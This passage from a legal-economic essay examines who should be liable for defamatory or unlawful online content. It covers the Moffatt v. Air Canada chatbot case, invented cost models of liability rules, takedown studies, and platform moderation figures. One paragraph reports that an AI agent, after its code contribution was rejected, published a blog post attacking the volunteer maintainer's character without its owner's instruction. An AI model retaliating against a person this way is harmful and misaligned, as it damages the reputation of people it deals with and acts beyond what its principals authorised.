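Operators have occasionally tried to treat the program as a separate speaker. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot's answer stated that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

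Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

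*Moffatt*, a small consumer decision that did not concern libel, is one of the clearest applications of the substitution argument. An airline would be responsible for careless advice from an employee at its ticket counter, and it could not avoid that responsibility by installing a chatbot. The comparison works because the chatbot had one obvious human counterpart and nobody else could have been the author of its advice.

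The argument that a program is its own legal person could become less far-fetched. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Delaware officials that month proposed a new kind of company that would give legal personality to firms that run autonomously. A claimant could then sue the firm itself, but that would help little if the firm had no money. It would also give the people behind the firm a reason to have the program make statements for them.

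AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one, have already published attacks on people. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code because the project wanted contributions of that kind to come from people. The agent then published a blog post that attacked his character and accused him of prejudice. The agent's anonymous owner later said they had not told it to write the post.

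Much of an attack like that may be opinion, which libel law generally protects. If the post had contained a false accusation of fact, the owner would have had a weak argument that nobody published it. They had set up the agent and enabled it to post, which would probably satisfy the Australian test of a voluntary act of participation. The owner is also more like the newspaper proprietor than a forum host, because no outside user supplied the words. An American court would still have to decide whether the owner was at fault, and leaving an agent to publish about named people without review is at least evidence of negligence.

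The company that developed the underlying AI model is further removed from the publication because it did not choose the task, run the blog or give the agent access to it. But it trained the model that produced the words, and an injured person who cannot identify the anonymous owner may have nobody else to sue. In that case, the Munich court's reasoning about a gap in protection would support holding the developer liable, but its reasoning about control would support holding the owner liable.

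## What each rule leads operators to do

Supporters of the substitution argument expect liability to make operators more careful, while supporters of the knowledge argument expect it to make them delete lawful posts. Both could be right about the same company, because an operator that takes more care to remove unlawful posts can also become careless about deleting lawful ones.

Suppose a social network receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 are unlawful. It can use a filter that catches 90% of the unlawful posts but also wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. The filter would stop 900 unlawful posts and about 100,000 lawful ones every day. These figures and the prices that follow are invented.

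### Strict liability

Suppose the network must pay $1,000 for each unlawful post it leaves up, and that this equals the harm the post does. It pays $1 million a day without the filter and $100,000 with it, for the 100 posts that get through. The filter saves the network $900,000 a day but loses it about 100,000 lawful posts, so the network gains from filtering whenever a lawful post is worth less than about $9 to it.

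A free network probably earns far less than that from an ordinary post. If it earns one cent a post, it gives up about $1,000 to save $900,000. But a post may be worth much more to its author and readers. If it is worth $20 to them, the filter destroys about $2 million of value a day to prevent $900,000 of harm, and the network will still use the filter because other people bear the loss.

The network would even prefer a stricter filter. One that caught 95% of the unlawful posts but blocked 5% of the lawful ones would save it another $50,000 and block about 400,000 more lawful posts. A company would still gain from the change if each lawful post was worth less than about 12 cents to it. The network also wouldn't pay reviewers $1 a post to check what the milder filter had blocked, because they would cost about $101,000 a day and the posts they restored would earn $1,000.

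Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when an operator removes other people's lawful speech to protect itself. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court feared that booksellers would do the same, and EFF cites this risk in defending legal protection for online services.

*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) explains why a hosting company is more likely to censor than a person who publishes her own material. In its example, a website owner posts photographs worth 200 each. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph causes 1,000 in harm and leads to the same amount in damages. She can check the photographs in two ways, each costing 20 a photograph. The cautious method finds half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. The aggressive method finds 60% but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones.

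An owner who runs her own server chooses the cautious method, which leaves her with 120 a photograph instead of 110, because she counts the lawful pictures she would lose. A hosting company paid a fixed fee chooses the aggressive method because it costs the company 60 a photograph instead of 70. Hamdani expects the removal of lawful material to be a smaller problem for an auction site, which takes a share of each sale and loses money when it removes a lawful listing.

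### Liability after notice

Now suppose the network is liable only for posts it keeps up after a complaint. Each day people complain about 500 of the unlawful posts and 2,000 lawful ones. One complaint in five is justified, so ignoring a complaint costs the network $200 on average, while deleting the post costs it a cent. Even if an employee could settle each complaint correctly for $30, investigating them all would cost $75,000 a day, and deleting all 2,500 posts would cost $25.

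The number of lawful posts lost falls from about 100,000 to 2,000. But 500 unlawful posts stay up because nobody complains about them, and victims of the other unlawful posts bear any harm done before removal. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used measured delays in a simulation of how posts spread, and found that prompt removal markedly reduced the spread of illegal content. It also warned that very fast removal may be less accurate.

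Complainants choose the 2,000 lawful posts, so these are not a random sample either. Two lawyers for Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, describe some of these complaints in Techdirt's *Why (Allegedly) Defamatory Content On WordPress.com Doesn't Come Down*. A defence contractor complained repeatedly about a whistleblower's posts on corruption. A large European drug company tried to disable a blog about bad experiences with its products, and a court later found that the blog's claims were true.

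Automattic does not remove material as defamatory without a court order, and as a result it has more than twenty defamation cases pending at any time. The lawyers chose examples that favour the policy, but Automattic's conduct still qualifies the prediction that operators will delete whatever people complain about. Its customers are bloggers, who might leave a host that deleted their work on request, so a post is worth much more to Automattic than to the imaginary network.

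### Liability for careless design

Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether a reasonable operator would have built the system this way, and it could count everyone's losses. If a lawful post is worth $20, the filter alone does more harm than good, so the network isn't careless to do without it. But if the network combines the filter with reviewers who can recognise unlawful posts, it can prevent $900,000 of harm for about $101,000. A court could reasonably call it careless not to do that, which would give the network a reason to pay for reviewers that it lacks under strict liability or liability after notice. The victims of the 100 posts that still got through would bear their own losses.

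*Rebooting Cybertort Law* (Rustad and Koenig, 2005) proposed a limited version of this rule for the United States: a duty of care to remove or block continuing wrongs.

Negligence is harder for judges to apply than strict liability. Hamdani points out that under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also find out what precautions cost and which ones the defendant took. There is also a risk that victims of unlawful posts will sue and people whose posts were wrongly blocked will not. Judges who see only what a filter missed may come to expect filters that are too strict.

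### Immunity

If the network is immune, it pays no damages for unlawful posts and will filter only as much as its users and advertisers want. Immunity still gives it more reason to filter than *Prodigy* did, since that ruling made filtering itself a ground for strict liability. Victims of the unlawful posts that remain bear the harm, unless they can find the people who wrote them and make them pay.

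Commercial pressure can lead operators to moderate a great deal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not because someone had reported illegal content. The figure exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of decision, because those terms also forbid much that is illegal.

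But a company can change its mind about how much to moderate. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a count of comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, cut back its proactive enforcement. Threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000. The comparison can't rule out other causes, such as angrier politics, and many of the slurs would be lawful in the United States.

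| Rule | What the imaginary network does | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Filters harshly and does not review what it blocks | The network pays for the unlawful posts it misses; authors and readers lose 100,000 or more lawful posts |
| Liability after notice | Deletes whatever people complain about | Victims of the 500 posts nobody reports, and authors of 2,000 lawful posts |
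| Liability for careless design | Filters and pays reviewers, if courts weigh the costs correctly | Victims of the 100 posts that a careful system misses |
| Immunity | Filters as much as users and advertisers want | Victims of up to 1,000 posts |

### What happened with copyright notices

American copyright law has long encouraged operators to remove material after a notice, so it offers a test of the second rule. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) describes a random sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search. Legal researchers checked the sample by hand and found that nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material targeted for removal did not match the work it was said to copy, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in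 the whole set. The law lets the person who posted the material contest a removal, but the researchers found no sign in their samples that anyone had.

In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, an even higher share, about 70%, raised serious questions. But one person sent more than half of those requests, and without hers the share was 36.8%, according to the summary of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*.

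Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google, which had helped fund the research. The researchers disclosed the funding and stated that Google had no say in their methods or results. The objection about the sample is still sound, so the 30% figure can't be applied to notices in general. Some questionable requests may also be justified, and Google may have refused some of the bad ones.

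Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen operators and senders of notices. Most operators received relatively few notices and still had people review them, so they behaved better than the example predicts. Operators that received huge numbers had turned to automatic processing. Urban and colleagues thought fear of very large copyright damages biased operators towards removal.

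### Recent figures on both kinds of error

Meta now publishes an estimate of how many of its removals are correct, based on samples of its decisions that people label, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was a mistake, but mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Even so, if users posted 200 billion items in a quarter and Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of them, it would have made 100 million mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

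On the imaginary network, by contrast, fewer than one blocked post in a hundred is unlawful. The results differ partly because Meta's rules forbid some fairly common things, such as nudity, whereas only one post in 10,000 on the imaginary network is unlawful. Meta also doesn't pay $1,000 for every post it misses, so it has less reason to block doubtful posts. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of what it would do under strict liability.

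Meta's data confirm that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that the prevalence of violent and graphic posts on Facebook rose slightly early that year, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the increase partly to its efforts to make fewer wrongful removals.

Outside reviewers have found both kinds of error too. Under the DSA, users in the European Union can take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the roughly 2,900 cases where the Centre saw the content, it disagreed with 52% of platforms' decisions to remove a post and 63% of their decisions to leave one up. The rate was 70% for posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and 80% for suspected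 scams, though there were only 45 scam cases.

People bring the cases they think they can win, and three campaign groups brought over 1,000 of the cases about posts left up, so these percentages are not error rates for the platforms as a whole. The reviewers apply each platform's own rules and do not decide whether a post is illegal. The percentages also leave out more than 7,000 cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content.

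Platforms also reverse many of their own decisions. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions internally over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' reports that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. Neither figure includes decisions that users didn't appeal.

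An operator can also show a doubtful post to fewer people instead of removing it. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that this lowers a platform's risk of a copyright suit. The person who posted it sees only a drop in visitors, which could have many causes, and the ranking system is a trade secret. Counts of removals don't include this kind of collateral censorship. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026.

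### Placing liability on the cheapest preventer

Many economists would place liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) applies this idea to computer viruses, starting with the example of a delivery van driver. If the driver can pay for any accident and bargain easily with the employer, it makes little difference which of them the law holds liable, because they will assign each precaution by contract to whoever can take it more cheaply. The law needs to make the employer liable when victims cannot find the driver, when the driver has no money or when bargaining is too difficult.

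Anonymous libel meets these conditions. The plumber's enemy is hard to find and may have no money, and the plumber has no contract with the website. The operator can delete the post quickly.

But Lichtman and Posner treat control as only one requirement for liability. A telephone company could prevent some crank calls by monitoring its customers, but they would still not make it liable, because monitoring would invade people's privacy and interfere with legitimate calls. The same objection applies much more to libel than to viruses, because deleting an accusation may silence someone who is telling the truth, whereas nobody loses anything of value when a virus is deleted.

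Lichtman and Posner reject Hamdani's view that the risk of overreaction is a reason to limit liability. They attribute the problem to benefits that other people get when someone goes online, which the provider isn't paid for. A restaurant also brings customers to the shops next door, but nobody relaxes the health code for that reason. Lichtman and Posner would keep the liability and subsidise internet access.

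A subsidy could keep customers online, but it would do little for individual posts. To save the lawful posts in the example, a government would have to identify them and pay the network about $9 for each. Authors could pay instead, since a blocked post carries an expected liability of about $9 and some authors value theirs at $20. But people determined to spread a lie would pay too, which would raise the price for everyone else.

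The two sides also disagree about harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented. Hamdani would not hold the operator liable for it, because the liability is meant to prevent wrongs by users. Lichtman and Posner see a possible use for such liability, since a business that pays for unavoidable harm will do less of whatever causes it. A social network held liable this way would carry fewer posts, including lawful ones.

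Perry and Zarsky look for the combination of speaker and platform liability that deals with anonymous defamation most efficiently. One combination would make the operator liable only if it could not identify the author to a court. Operators would then have a reason to find out who their users are, but whistleblowers would lose much of their protection.

### Cheaper review, and what it cannot find out

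Checking everything is becoming easier, and much of the case against liability has rested on the claim that nobody can do it. If software can read a post for a hundredth of a cent, reading all 10 million costs the imaginary network $1,000 a day, as much as one unlawful post. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. Schneier and Sanders feared that firms would replace paid people with software, and this is now happening to reviewers as well as writers.

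Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that the company's newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages.

Some of Meta's employees, however, told the *Guardian* that its moderation systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts may be accurate, because a system can improve on average while doing worse on unusual cases. Software can also repeat one fault very quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports,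 H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Better software changes the result in the example. A filter that caught 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the lawful ones would stop 950 unlawful posts and about 10,000 lawful ones. At $20 per lawful post, it would destroy about $200,000 of value while preventing $950,000 of harm, so it would be worth using even without reviewers. Under a negligence rule, an operator could therefore be careless today for not using the kind of filter that would have done more harm than good ten years ago.

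Libel is harder, because an operator can seldom tell from the text of an accusation whether it is true. Suppose the network receives 1,000 posts that accuse named tradesmen of theft, 900 of them true and 100 false, all worded similarly. A perfect reader would find all 1,000 but could not tell which were false. Under strict liability, the network would block them all unless a true accusation was worth more than about $111 to it.

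More facts would help, and software can collect some of them cheaply by searching court records, asking the author for an invoice or writing to the plumber. An employee handling a million ads a month could not do this. These checks would expose some falsehoods, such as an invented conviction. But the plumber will deny the theft whether or not he committed it, and an author can forge an invoice. Automattic's lawyers also point out that a host cannot compel anyone to produce evidence or testify.

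The operator can therefore stop a libel more easily than anyone else, but it is rarely the best placed to recognise one, because the author and the plumber both know more about what happened. A duty of care could take account of this by requiring the operator to ask the author to support the claim, tell the plumber about the post, show his reply beside it and keep records that would let a court identify the author. The operator would not have to decide who is telling the truth.
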